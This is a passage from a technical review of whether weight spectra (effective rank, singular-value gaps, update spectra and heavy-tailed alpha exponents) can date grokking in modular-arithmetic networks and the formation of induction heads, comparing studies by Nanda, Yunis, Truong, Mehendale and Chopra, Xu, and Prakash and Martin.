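| LLC of the whole model | Text like the training data | About 200 GPU hours for one run of a 3-million-parameter model | Stages LM1 to LM4, including both halves of the induction circuit | Poor sampler settings can give wrong values; it does not identify the heads or the mechanism |
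| Refined LLC of one head | Text, which the researcher can vary | A separate set of samples for every head and checkpoint | Groups of heads with the same function | The grouping needs complete training curves, and the order of values is more reliable than their size |
| Hessian statistics | Training examples | Estimated from a batch of 1,024 examples; the full matrix grows with the square of the number of weights | One of four stage boundaries in the regression model | The steepest directions dominate, and different kinds of flatness look the same |
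| Loss curve | Training or test data | Almost nothing beyond ordinary training | The bump in Olsson and colleagues' models; two of four boundaries in the regression model | It did not clearly show the stages of the two-layer language model, and it can't locate a change in particular heads |

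## Can weights alone show when a network groks modular arithmetic?

Grokking is a jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. Small networks often grok modular arithmetic, and researchers know in detail what the trained networks compute, so they can compare spectral signals with a known mechanism. In transformers, effective rank falls while test accuracy is rising, and it falls fastest about 900 steps after grokking, whether a network groks early or late. In simpler networks, the fall comes thousands of steps later and depends more on the optimiser than on the mechanism. Weight spectra can therefore help to date grokking in some networks, but mostly once it is under way.

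### Addition on a circle

Modular addition keeps only the remainder of a sum, so 100 + 20 gives 7 modulo 113. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested them on the rest. The networks soon fitted the training pairs but did badly on the others until about step 10,000, when test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent.

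The trained networks treat each number as an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The embedding matrix turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). The first, for instance, equals cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).
3. The output matrices give each candidate answer c a logit proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct.

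With only one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. For k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 and the correct answer scores 1, because 14 × 8 is 112, one short of the 113 that makes a full turn. The main network that Nanda and colleagues analysed uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores about 1.4.

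Removing the five key frequencies from the network reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing the others slightly improved performance. Each frequency needs one direction for its cosine and one for its sine, so the algorithm needs about ten. As expected, ten directions are enough to reproduce the matrix that maps MLP neurons to logits, with an error below 0.55 per cent of the matrix's size.

This makes modular addition a good case for a rank signal. A network that has grokked addition can discard most of its directions, whereas an induction head needs many to match and copy arbitrary tokens. However, the prediction mainly concerns the embedding, MLP and output weights rather than the QK and OV matrices of attention heads.

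### Progress measures from weights and from data

Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases: memorisation of the training pairs, formation of the circuit, and cleanup, when weight decay removes the memorised part. They tracked these phases with two progress measures that require running the model on data. Restricted loss keeps only the key frequencies and falls as the circuit learns to give correct answers by itself. Excluded loss removes the key frequencies, so on training pairs it rises as memorisation disappears. Both begin to change before test accuracy jumps, which happens during cleanup, after the circuit has formed. Both also require the key frequencies, which the researcher takes from the trained network.

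The weights alone also give the total squared weight, which weight decay pushes down, and a measure of how strongly the embedding concentrates on a few frequencies. In the main network that Nanda and colleagues studied, only six frequencies had a non-negligible size in the trained embedding.

Total squared weight is an unreliable sign of grokking. Truong held it constant throughout training in a set of MLPs, and they still grokked. Mehendale and Chopra (2026, *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*) trained another set of MLPs to add modulo 97, and their total squared weight roughly doubled between steps 20,000 and 100,000, well after grokking.

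Mehendale and Chopra also tested a measure of frequency concentration, the Fourier inverse participation ratio. They scaled each hidden unit's weights to length one, took their Fourier transform, and added up the fourth powers of the components:

Fourier IPR = average over units of Σ |ŵ(f)|⁴

A pure wave has two equal components, at f and 97 − f, each with half the total squared size, so it scores 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Unstructured weights score about 0.02 to 0.03. For a transformer, the formula was applied to the embedding.

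The Fourier measure rose before grokking in nearly every network that grokked. It also rose past the same alarm threshold in all seven transformers that memorised without generalising, and in all five MLPs trained on random labels. The threshold was only three standard deviations above the early-training average, so a small rise could cross it. The measure's final level might separate the groups better than the alarm did, but it would only help a researcher who already suspected that the mechanism was periodic.

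### A fall in rank that accompanies the transition

Measuring effective rank requires no assumption about frequencies. In the doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tracked effective rank in a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition and a 12-layer MLP that learned to recognise handwritten digits. In both networks, the validation loss dropped suddenly just as the weights began to move to low rank.

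This comparison is coarse. The main plot for the transformer shows one random seed, because different seeds grok at different times. Yunis also plots the entropy of the singular values instead of the effective rank, which is the exponential of that entropy. This makes changes look smaller. If effective rank fell from 100 to 50, the entropy would fall only from 4.6 to 3.9. The plot therefore makes it hard to see whether the rank began to fall shortly before or shortly after the loss.

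Mehendale and Chopra trained transformers from 30 seeds and saved a checkpoint every 250 steps. Their design follows that of Nanda and colleagues, including the strong weight decay. They defined the grokking step as the first with 95 per cent test accuracy, and 29 seeds grokked. All 29 had fitted their training pairs by step 250, but the grokking step varied from 6,500 to 21,000. These differences in timing make it possible to tell whether rank follows memorisation or grokking.

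The effective rank of the MLP's input weights fell twice. Weight decay caused the first fall, which had nothing to do with grokking. The decay multiplied the weights by 0.999 at each step, so by step 4,000 the random starting weights had shrunk to 2 per cent of their original size. Random weights spread over all directions, so losing them lowered effective rank to about 60 per cent of its starting value in every seed. A simple alarm for falling rank would have gone off during this period, thousands of steps too early.

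The second fall tracked grokking closely. Its steepest point came an average of 905 steps after grokking, with a standard deviation of 506, and the timings of the two had a correlation of 0.99. If the fall had followed memorisation, it would have come at about the same step in every seed.

After step 4,000, effective rank fell by about 60 per cent in the seeds that grokked, but by only 15 to 23 per cent in seven transformers that memorised without generalising. Six of those seven had weaker weight decay, which itself affects rank. The seventh is the cleanest comparison because it had the same weight decay as the seeds that grokked, and its effective rank fell by 15 per cent.

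A comparison at a fixed step leads to the same conclusion. At step 12,500, seeds that had not yet grokked needed an average of 72 singular values to make up 99 per cent of the energy in the MLP's input weights. Seeds that had already grokked needed 32, and the seed that never grokked needed 86.

### Falling rank marks cleanup

Mehendale and Chopra also counted how many of a matrix's strongest directions they had to keep to change the network's outputs by no more than 10 per cent. They call a fall in this count "subspace crystallization". The count shows which directions matter for the outputs, but computing it requires test inputs as well as the weights.

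In the transformers, the count was 27 to 53 per matrix 3,000 steps before grokking, 11 to 17 at the grokking step, and 9 to 14 another 3,000 steps later. Combining this with the progress measures of Nanda and colleagues gives the following average order for the 29 seeds:

| Event | Steps relative to 95% test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Restricted loss is halfway down | 1,966 before |
| Second fall in effective rank begins | 1,888 before |
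| Excluded loss is halfway up | 1,026 before |
| Outputs depend on half as many surplus directions, in three of the four matrices | 740 to 960 before |
| Effective rank falls fastest | 905 after |

The generalising circuit was already half formed, as measured by restricted loss, when effective rank began its second fall. The number of directions the outputs depend on then fell at about the same time as the memorised solution disappeared, so falling rank mainly marks the removal of that solution. This limits how far findings from grokking apply to induction heads, which form early in training, when a language model has no comparable memorised solution to remove.

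Yunis found one possible earlier sign in the transformer's singular vectors. The leading directions of the embedding and the first attention matrix gradually lined up, starting early in training with directions of moderate strength and later including the strongest ones. The digit classifier did not show this progression, and Yunis did not test whether transformers that fail to grok show it.

### A later and different fall in MLPs

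The MLPs of Mehendale and Chopra behaved differently. They had one hidden layer of 128 units and learned the same addition task. Over 15 seeds, the effective rank of the first layer moved as follows:

| Step | Stage | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Random weights | 114.6 |
| 8,000 | Most training pairs memorised | About 116 |
| 12,500 | Test accuracy about 95% | 115.9 |
| 20,000 | Test accuracy 100% | 114.4 |
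| 100,000 | End of training | 104.0 |

Effective rank rose slightly while the network memorised and stayed near its peak while it grokked. It did not fall 1 per cent below its peak until about step 19,000, more than 6,000 steps after grokking. This order held in all 15 seeds, and in 30 further runs on multiplication modulo 97 and addition modulo 113.

The late fall in effective rank came from a few directions outgrowing the rest, so it wasn't a cleanup either. Between steps 20,000 and 100,000, the largest singular value doubled, while the weakest 63 directions stayed about the same size.

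The optimiser, AdamW, causes the late fall in effective rank. It divides each update by an estimate of the gradient's recent size plus a tiny constant, ε, which prevents division by zero. After grokking, the gradients became so small that ε dominated the sum. With a learning rate of 0.001 and ε of 10⁻⁸, AdamW then acted like gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000, which was high enough for the leading directions to keep growing. When Mehendale and Chopra raised ε to 10⁻⁶ at step 20,000, effective rank rose to 117.8 by the end instead of falling, and test accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. These MLPs can therefore keep their generalising solution without a late fall in rank.

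Yunis saw neither grokking nor low rank without enough weight decay, except that a network trained on 90 per cent of the data generalised without it, and its effective rank fell at the same time. The MLPs grokked at about step 12,700 even without weight decay, and their effective rank then fell by 15 per cent. Contrary to what one might expect, it fell by only 0.5 per cent under strong weight decay, because the decay held back the growth of the leading directions.

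The MLPs also show a problem with the common practice of measuring a solution's rank by deleting weak directions until accuracy drops. By this test, the first layer needed 110 directions at step 12,500 and only 65 at step 20,000. Yet keeping the outputs within 10 per cent took about 122 directions both before grokking and at step 20,000. The correct answer's lead over the other answers had grown, so cruder approximations of the network could still produce it.

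### Forcing the rank down

If low rank causes grokking, imposing it early should make the network grok sooner. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by writing a weight matrix as a product AB, whose inner width caps the rank. Training a product differs from training a single matrix even with no cap, so the fair comparison is with a full-width product. The table gives their results for transformers, with five seeds per setting. The average grokking step covers only the seeds that grokked.

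| Cap on rank | MLP input weights: seeds that grokked | Average step | Embedding: seeds that grokked | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full-width product) | 5 | 14,100 | 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 | 14,350 | 1 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 | 16,312 | 4 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 | 16,417 | 0 | – |
| 8 | 1 | 12,500 | 0 | – |

A finished network needs only about 13 directions in its MLP input weights and 8 in its embedding, but caps above those numbers often prevented grokking. Training may require spare directions to reach a solution that uses only a few. The details are uncertain with so few seeds. For example, a cap of 24 on the embedding did less harm than a cap of 32, which is probably due to chance.

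The MLPs show why the full-width control matters. Writing the first layer as a product, even without a cap, moved grokking from about step 12,500 to step 1,700. Adding a cap of 32 delayed it to step 4,100. Without the control, the cap would seem to have made grokking three times faster, when it actually more than doubled the steps needed. Mehendale and Chopra also lowered the first layer's rank by penalizing the sum of its singular values. At step 11,500, effective rank was 79 with the penalty and 116 without it, and the penalty delayed grokking by 3,500 steps.

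Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a signature of grokking, not its cause. Their experiments support only the narrower claim that imposing low rank from the start does not help. Capping the rank also restricts memorisation and the search for useful frequencies, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of compression during the transition. A complementary test would be to train a transformer freely, then stop its rank from falling when test accuracy begins to rise.

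### When compression ends

Truong instead measured when the embedding's effective rank finishes falling. Truong dated grokking to when test accuracy reached 90 per cent, and compression to the first later step at which the rank had completed 90 per cent of the fall that remained after grokking. In MLPs that learned addition and multiplication modulo 59, compression finished 17,000 to 18,000 steps after grokking, which is about as many steps as the networks had taken to grok.

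Truong presents this as a correction to Yunis and colleagues, who claimed in earlier work included in the thesis that low rank and generalisation coincide. Both can be right, because Yunis describes when the rank begins to fall and Truong describes when it has nearly finished falling. Truong's definition also places compression after grokking, so only the length of the delay is informative, and that depends on the tolerance. The delay is about 0.65 times the grokking time if compression requires 80 per cent of the remaining fall, and 1.46 times if it requires 95 per cent.

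The delay matters because researchers may mistake the rank at the grokking step for a property of the finished circuit. Truong trained MLPs with the total size of their weights held at different levels. At the grokking step, the networks at two neighbouring levels had effective ranks of 46 and 48. By the end of training, the first had fallen only to 42 and the second to 12. The first network never quite reached 100 per cent test accuracy.

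The rank reached after grokking can also be misleading, because it may not be final. In some MLPs that Truong trained with weak weight decay, the rank settled at about 22 after grokking, then fell to about 4 much later, as the overall size of the weights doubled. This resembles the late growth of leading directions that Mehendale and Chopra traced to the optimiser, although Truong did not test that explanation.

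Architecture also affects how much of the fall comes before grokking. Truong calculated this share as

share before grokking = (starting rank − rank at grokking) / (starting rank − final rank)

The share was 0.87 in a transformer without layer normalisation, 0.66 in an MLP, and 0.25 in the same transformer with layer normalisation. Truong suspected that layer normalisation delays compression by making a network insensitive to the scale of its inputs. To check, Truong rescaled the embedding's output in the same way but left out the rest of layer normalisation. The share was then 0.90, so scale insensitivity alone does not explain the delay.

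These shares include the fading of the random starting weights. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, which also had no layer normalisation, about 78 per cent of the embedding's total fall in effective rank came before grokking. For the MLP input weights the figure was about 68 per cent, or 37 per cent when they counted only the second fall. Truong's 0.87 may therefore be mostly fading that would have happened anyway. If the networks with layer normalisation grokked sooner, their starting weights had less time to fade, which could explain part of the difference. Truong's comparison used only a few seeds.

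### The gap between the largest singular values

Another possible sign of grokking is a gap between the first and second singular values of a matrix, which opens when one direction becomes dominant. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, looked for such a gap in the query weights of transformers on two tasks:

- Dyck: the network reads a string of brackets and gives the nesting depth at each position. It trains on only 50 strings.
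- SCAN: the network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions.

For each task, Xu trained three seeds with strong weight decay, all of which grokked, and three controls without weight decay, none of which did. The gap started at about 0.03 in every run. On Dyck, it grew to as much as 1.89 in the networks that grokked and at most 0.14 in the controls. On SCAN, it ended between 0.19 and 0.62 in the networks that grokked and stayed below 0.04 in the controls.

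The gap was still small when the networks grokked, and it kept widening long afterwards. The Dyck networks grokked between steps 600 and 1,400, and in one of them the second singular value had fallen nearly to zero by step 20,000. Xu concludes that weight decay was compressing networks that had already generalised.

In Xu's account, the order is different for modular arithmetic, with the gap opening before grokking. That result comes from Xu's earlier work, and the new paper describes the order as predicted in one place and observed in another. The result also deserves caution because, in Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, each head's query weights shrink to a single direction whether or not the network groks. Each head needs only one query because only the final position produces an answer, and that position always holds the equals sign. In a network of that design, a gap in a head's query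 weights would open even without grokking.

The runs that grokked used weight decay, while the controls did not grok and used none, so comparing them can't separate the effect of grokking from that of weight decay. A better control would be networks trained on random labels with the same weight decay. These networks could not generalise, so any gap that still opened would have to come from weight decay or memorisation.

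Xu also tracked how far the query and key matrices are from commuting, meaning that the order of multiplication makes no difference:

‖W_Q W_K − W_K W_Q‖

In all six networks that grokked, this quantity fell during training, but the fall paused at or before the grokking step. The pause came at step 600 in all three Dyck networks, which grokked at steps 600, 1,000 and 1,400. It came at step 1,500 in all three SCAN networks, which grokked at steps 2,500, 3,000 and 4,000. Because the pause came at the same step in every network trained on the same task, its timing can't predict which of them will grok earlier.

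The quantity is also hard to interpret because the change of basis T described earlier can alter it without changing what the head does. The gap in the query weights has the same problem.

### Spectra of weight updates

Some studies compute singular values from the changes in the weights between checkpoints. These update spectra also require no data, but they can collapse even when the weights do not have low rank. Suppose a matrix has singular values (1, 1, 1, 1) and only weight decay acts on it, shrinking it by 0.1 per cent per step. The weights keep an effective rank of 4, but every update points in the same direction, towards zero, so a set of successive updates has only one nonzero singular value.

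To calculate update spectra, Xu treated the change in all attention weights between two checkpoints as one long vector, then stacked successive vectors as the rows of a matrix, using three for Dyck and five for SCAN. In the "spectral edge" framework, Xu looks for changes in the gaps between this matrix's singular values. The relevant gap here is between the squares of the second and third singular values.

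In all six networks that grokked, this gap was smaller at the grokking step than at its earlier peak. It had shrunk 47- to 50-fold in four of them, 31-fold in another, and 4.5-fold in the last. Xu interprets this as the updates collapsing onto a single direction at the moment the network generalises.

Smaller updates could produce the same result, because the formula squares the singular values. If every update becomes seven times smaller without changing direction, the gap shrinks 49-fold. Ratios of singular values would avoid this problem, and the ratio Xu reports stayed at about 2 to 6 without a dramatic spike. The spacing of checkpoints also matters. In the two runs Xu repeated with more frequent checkpoints, the gap went up and down instead of falling steadily. Xu counts no false alarms among the six controls, but they never grokked, so they have no grokking step for the same comparison.

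Xu also measured how much of the variation in the weights' whole path since the start of training lay along one direction. This share began to fall before grokking on Dyck and modular arithmetic but after it on SCAN, so the order of events in update spectra also varies between tasks.

### Before, during or after generalisation

The studies of weight spectra date different events, as the table shows.

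| Study and network | Change in the spectrum | When it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Yunis, transformer | Effective rank begins to fall | With the drop in validation loss |
| Mehendale and Chopra, transformer | Second fall in effective rank begins | 1,750 steps after 10% test accuracy (median), 1,888 before 95% (mean) |
| Mehendale and Chopra, transformer | Effective rank falls fastest | 905 steps after 95% test accuracy |
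| Mehendale and Chopra, MLP | Effective rank is 1% below its peak | 6,367 steps after 95% test accuracy |
| Truong, MLP | 90% of the remaining fall is complete | 17,000 to 18,000 steps after 90% test accuracy |
| Xu, transformers on Dyck and SCAN | A gap opens in the query weights | Mostly after 95% test accuracy |

In transformers that learn modular addition, rank falls as the network generalises. Which appears to come first depends on the test accuracy taken to mark generalisation. The second fall in rank began after test accuracy reached 10 per cent in 28 of the 29 seeds, but before it reached 50 per cent in 25 of them.

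The threshold matters even more when training is unstable. One of Xu's Dyck networks, trained at a high learning rate, first reached 98 per cent test accuracy at step 900 but did not hold it for three evaluations in a row until step 11,900. A spectral change at step 5,000 would come after grokking if grokking is dated to when the network first reached 98 per cent, but before it if the network must hold that accuracy for three evaluations.

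The difference between transformers and MLPs is real, however. In Mehendale and Chopra's MLPs, test accuracy reached 100 per cent thousands of steps before effective rank began its main fall, so no accuracy threshold would reverse the order. Using falling rank to date grokking in those networks would give a date too late by about half the time they took to grok.

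## Do heavy-tailed spectral exponents track learning?

The heavy-tail exponent, alpha, measures how quickly a weight matrix's large squared singular values become rarer as their size increases. In a small image classifier, alpha fell towards 2 as test accuracy rose, and fell below 2 around the time accuracy later collapsed. In a small transformer, alpha fell to about 2 as test accuracy peaked, but rose almost to its starting value during the collapse. Researchers have mainly compared alpha with how well networks generalise. A single attention head has too few singular values to estimate alpha precisely.

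### Heavy-tailed self-regularisation

Heavy-tailed self-regularisation is a theory of how training changes the distribution of a weight matrix's squared singular values. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, Martin and Mahoney (2018) treat a trained matrix as random noise plus a learned signal. They argue that training gives the weights structure even without weight decay or similar constraints. The distribution can pass through five phases as the signal grows, and they add a sixth for matrices that lose rank.

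| Phase | Squared singular values |
|---|---|
| Random-like | They follow the Marchenko-Pastur law |
| Bleeding-out | A few lie at or just beyond the bulk edge |
| Bulk+spikes | Clear outliers stand apart from the bulk |
| Bulk-decay | The bulk edge blurs into a tail |
| Heavy-tailed | No bulk edge remains, and the distribution resembles a power law |
| Rank-collapse | Many are zero |

The phases describe finished networks as well as stages of training. Martin and Mahoney retrained LeNet5, a digit classifier from 1998, and found that the layer they examined was in the bulk+spikes phase, even though the network reached 99.25 per cent test accuracy. A network can therefore learn its task without developing a heavy tail. Most of the larger, more recent networks they examined were heavy-tailed. They also found that reducing the batch size from 500 to 2 moved a small image classifier from the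 random-like phase to the heavy-tailed phase and raised its accuracy.

### What alpha measures

In a power-law tail, the density of squared singular values at λ is proportional to λ^(−α), so a lower α means a heavier tail. The fraction of tail values that are more than x times the tail's starting point is x^(−(α − 1)). For x = 10, that fraction is one in 1,000 when α is 4, one in 100 when α is 3, and one in 10 when α is 2.

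Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, read alpha as follows:

- Above 5 or 6, the matrix is close to random.
- Between 2 and 5 or 6, it has learned structure and usually generalises well.
- At 2, it is ideally trained.
- Below 2, it may have overfitted the training data.

They treat an alpha of 2 as a hard cutoff, while the upper boundary depends on the matrix's shape. *SETOL* (2025), a theory by Charles Martin and Christopher Hinrichs, associates alpha values below 2 with an unusually large variance in the weights, because a power law without an upper limit has an infinite mean when alpha is 2 or less. But a real matrix has a finite number of singular values, so nothing has to change abruptly when its alpha passes 2. *SETOL* also reports occasional values below 2 in capable language models such as Llama.

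### Fitting the tail

Martin and his co-authors fit alpha with a method from Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*. If n squared singular values lie at or above a starting point λ_min, then

alpha = 1 + n / Σ ln(λ_i / λ_min)

standard error ≈ (alpha − 1) / √n

The method fits a power law from each candidate starting point and keeps the one whose fit has the smallest Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. This distance is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fit.

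Alpha depends heavily on where the tail is taken to start. Suppose the five largest squared singular values are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Starting the tail at 1 gives an alpha of 1.72, and starting it at 4 gives 2.44, which is on the other side of the supposed cutoff. Martin and Mahoney also assumed that the power law stops at the largest observed value. Under that assumption, alpha is exactly 1 from either starting point.

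The formula returns a number even if the data do not follow a power law. Clauset and colleagues therefore recommend testing the fit and comparing it with other distributions. Martin and Mahoney made this comparison for image-classifier layers with at least 512 singular values. In every case, a power law or truncated power law fitted better than an exponential or log-normal distribution. But they warn that the estimator works reasonably well only for exponents between about 1.5 and 3.5, a range that excludes the values that supposedly mark a random-like matrix.

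In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) always fit alpha to the larger half of the squared singular values instead of searching for a starting point. This rule gives an alpha of about 2.1 for a large square matrix of independent random numbers, which is close to the supposed ideal before any training. For a random matrix with the shape of one head's query weights in Pythia 1.4B, it gives about 5.9. An alpha near 2 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the fitting rule and the matrix's shape.

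### Alpha before and after a late collapse

Prakash and Martin tracked alpha with WeightWatcher, an open-source program for analysing weight spectra. Martin developed the program and helped develop the theory, so independent replications would be especially valuable.

In their first experiment, they trained an MLP with three layers of weights and 200 units in each hidden layer to recognise handwritten digits, using 1,000 images from MNIST. They made the starting weights eight times larger than usual and trained for 10 million steps using AdamW without weight decay. Test accuracy rose after about 100,000 steps and peaked at about a million. It then fell to around 50 per cent, while training accuracy remained perfect. They call this late collapse "anti-grokking".

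Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, also trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. It had a width of 128, four heads of size 32 and no layer normalisation. The paper's list of settings for the transformer doesn't include weight decay, which strongly affects both grokking and weight spectra. The transformer's test accuracy averaged 40 per cent before grokking, 97 per cent after it and 68 per cent during the collapse. The abstract describes accuracy as falling to chance in both experiments, but chance is 10 per cent for the digits and less than 1 per cent for addition.

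The table gives alpha in each phase. The transformer values for the query, key, value and output weights cover all four heads together.

| Weights | Before grokking | After grokking | During the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, first layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| MLP, second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| MLP, average | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Transformer, query | 4.04 | 2.86 | 3.17 |
| Transformer, key | 3.99 | 2.00 | 3.20 |
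| Transformer, value | 4.66 | 1.56 | 3.87 |
| Transformer, output | 3.85 | 1.57 | 4.04 |
| Transformer, average of eight matrices | 4.10 | 2.02 | 3.89 |

In the MLP, alpha separated the three phases. Prakash and Martin concluded in 2025 that alpha alone could separate them and that 2 was a universal target, although the MLP's average alpha was still 2.9 at its highest test accuracy. The formula above can't give an alpha below 1, so it can't produce the value of 0.9. Clauset and colleagues point out that an exponent below 1 makes sense only if the distribution has an upper limit, and that estimating it requires a different formula.

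The difference in alpha between the MLP's two layers may partly reflect their shapes. Prakash and Martin interpret the first layer's alpha of 5.0 as a sign that this layer, unlike the second, had not yet learned properly. But only the second layer's matrix is square, and random matrices of different shapes can have different alphas.

The transformer results contradict the simple reading of values below 2. Four of its eight matrices had an alpha below 2 when the network generalised best, and none did during the collapse, according to the averages. Prakash and Martin respond by treating any large departure from 2 as a warning. They describe the rise in alpha as catastrophic forgetting and caution that the fits during the collapse may be unreliable. Even so, alpha can't distinguish the collapse from the period before grokking, because the average alphas of 3.89 and 4.10 differ by much less than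 alpha varies between matrices.

The timing is also uncertain. In their 2025 paper, Prakash and Martin say alpha fell below 2 in the MLP just before and during the collapse. In 2026, they say this happened just after the drop in accuracy, but still describe it as an early warning. Their accounts of grokking also conflict. In one, test accuracy rose between 10,000 and 100,000 steps, when alpha fell sharply, and in another it rose after 100,000 steps.

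### Weight norm and other measures

Prakash and Martin compared alpha with four other measures in the MLP:

- The weight norm, or total size of the weights, kept growing without weight decay, both when the network grokked and when it collapsed.
- Activation sparsity, the share of neurons that are inactive, also kept rising and had similar values at peak accuracy and in the collapse.
- Absolute weight entropy, −Σ |w| ln |w| over all weights w, fell sharply during the collapse, but its fall had previously been proposed as a sign of generalisation.
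- Approximate local circuit complexity, which is how much the outputs change when 10 per cent of the weights are set to zero, stayed low throughout the collapse.

The weight norm and the absolute weight entropy need no data. Prakash and Martin prefer alpha because it has a fixed cutoff, whereas the other measures would have to be calibrated for each network, but this advantage is weaker for the transformer.

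The weight norm did better in another run with a starting scale of 4 instead of 8. It averaged 17.5 before grokking, 16.8 afterwards and 27.6 during the collapse, so it rose during the collapse but barely changed with grokking. Alpha changed in both transitions, averaging 6.4, 2.7 and 1.4 over the same three phases.

Weight decay largely prevented the collapse. With a weight decay of 0.01, the MLP's test accuracy dipped slightly after its peak and then stayed high for a long time, while alpha levelled off near 2. This fits the theory, but alpha would also stop changing if weight decay held the weights steady.

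In 2026, Prakash and Martin made alpha a secondary signal and relied mainly on what they call correlation traps. To find these, they shuffled a matrix's entries at random and looked for squared singular values far beyond the Marchenko-Pastur edge. In the transformer, they found no traps before or after grokking but three to seven per matrix during the collapse. The MLP's first layer averaged 7.5 traps during the collapse. For the MLP at its highest test accuracy, the 2025 table lists one trap per layer, but the 2026 table lists none. Traps also appeared in the run with weight decay, where accuracy fell only slightly.

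Traps can't reveal an induction circuit by themselves, because shuffling the weights destroys the arrangement that lets one head read another's output. Traps reflect the sizes of individual weights. In the MLP's first layer, a single weight about 42 times the typical size is enough to produce a trap.

### Alpha and a known mechanism

The modular-addition transformer offers the closest comparison between alpha and a known circuit. Prakash and Martin measured how much of the embedding matrix's energy lay in each frequency. The same three frequencies were strongest in all three phases, but their combined share of the energy changed greatly.

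| Phase | Share of embedding energy in the three frequencies | Average alpha of the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Before grokking | 28% | 2.81 |
| After grokking | 89% | 1.92 |
| During the collapse | 12% | 3.57 |

Alpha was lowest when the embedding was most concentrated on the frequencies that the addition algorithm uses. This suggests a link, but the comparison covers only three phases, and other changes in the network could have affected both quantities. It is also doubtful that a power law matches the mechanism, because three frequencies need only six directions, and Prakash and Martin note that many of the grokked network's layers had one or a few very large values instead of a well-formed tail.

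They call the grokked solution "rule-based memorization" and describe its layers as strongly overfitted, based on their spectra. But the network answered 97 per cent of unseen pairs correctly, so its spectrum is a poor reason to call it overfitted.

A simpler quantity showed the collapse more clearly in individual heads. For each head, Prakash and Martin computed the keys for all 113 numbers, subtracted their average and took the largest eigenvalue of the result. This was between 1.3 and 2.2 in the four heads after grokking and between 94 and 124 during the collapse. Alpha would not change if this growth came from all the singular values increasing by the same factor.

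### Estimating alpha for a single head

For a head in GPT-2 small, the fitted tail usually includes only some of the 64 singular values of its QK or OV matrix. The standard-error formula gives the following uncertainties. The last row is for a tail containing half the singular values of a whole-layer query matrix in the same model.

| Values in the tail | Standard error if alpha is 2 | If alpha is 3 | If alpha is 4 |
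|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 384 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

With 20 values in the tail and a fitted alpha of 3, an interval of two standard errors either side runs from 2.1 to 3.9, which covers much of the theory's well-trained range. Detecting a fall in alpha from 3 to 2.5 between two checkpoints, at two standard errors, would require about 100 values in each fit, which is more than the head has.

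These figures are a rough guide. The formula assumes independent values, but the singular values of a matrix tend to space themselves out, so the true sampling error may be smaller. Errors at neighbouring checkpoints may also partly cancel, because the spectra are similar. But the formula leaves out uncertainty about where the tail begins. A small change in the spectrum could move the chosen starting point and make alpha jump.

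Clauset and colleagues suggest using at least about 50 values to estimate alpha. In their tests, they needed about 1,000 values in the tail to locate its start well. Small samples also make it difficult to rule out other distributions. Martin and Mahoney themselves left out a layer of LeNet5 because it had only ten eigenvalues.

A more basic problem is that a forming induction head need not have a power-law spectrum. Take the earlier example of a head with 64 singular values of 1, some of which grow to 10. Its spectrum doesn't follow a power law, since it contains only two different values. If the tail starts at the lowest value, the fitted alpha is 14.9 after one direction has grown, 4.5 after four, 2.7 after eight, 1.9 after 16 and 1.4 after 32. Under the standard reading, the head would go from random to ideal to overfitted just by using more directions. Alpha also falls below 2 sooner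 if the directions become stronger, at the seventh direction if each grows to 100 rather than the 14th if each grows to 10.

This may help explain why power-law exponents ranked heads about as poorly as chance in Borodin and colleagues' test.

### Alpha in language models

Alpha is easier to estimate for the large matrices of whole layers, and researchers already use it during language-model training. *One LR Doesn't Fit All* (2026) uses it to set a separate learning rate for each layer and reports convergence up to 1.5 times faster. *AlphaDecay* (2025) uses it to choose weight decay for each type of matrix, having found heavier tails in the query and key weights of LLaMA-2-13B than in its MLP weights. These results suggest that alpha is informative about training. But with either method, alpha influences the updates, so a change in it could come from the training method or from a new mechanism.

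After pretraining, alpha can stay almost the same while a model's behaviour changes, much as the singular values did in Borodin and colleagues' OLMo 2 models. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found an alpha of about 2.85 in both Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 that had received further training. Llama 2 had a clearly different spectrum. They use this stability to help identify which base model a later model came from.

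Low values of alpha are also hard to interpret in large models. Prakash and Martin found many layers with an alpha below 2 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They suggested that these layers could harm performance in unpredictable ways, but did not test this.

None of these studies tests whether alpha tracks the formation of an induction head. *SETOL* reports that alpha falls during training, but a general decline across layers would not show when a particular circuit forms.

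## What else changes a weight spectrum at the same time?

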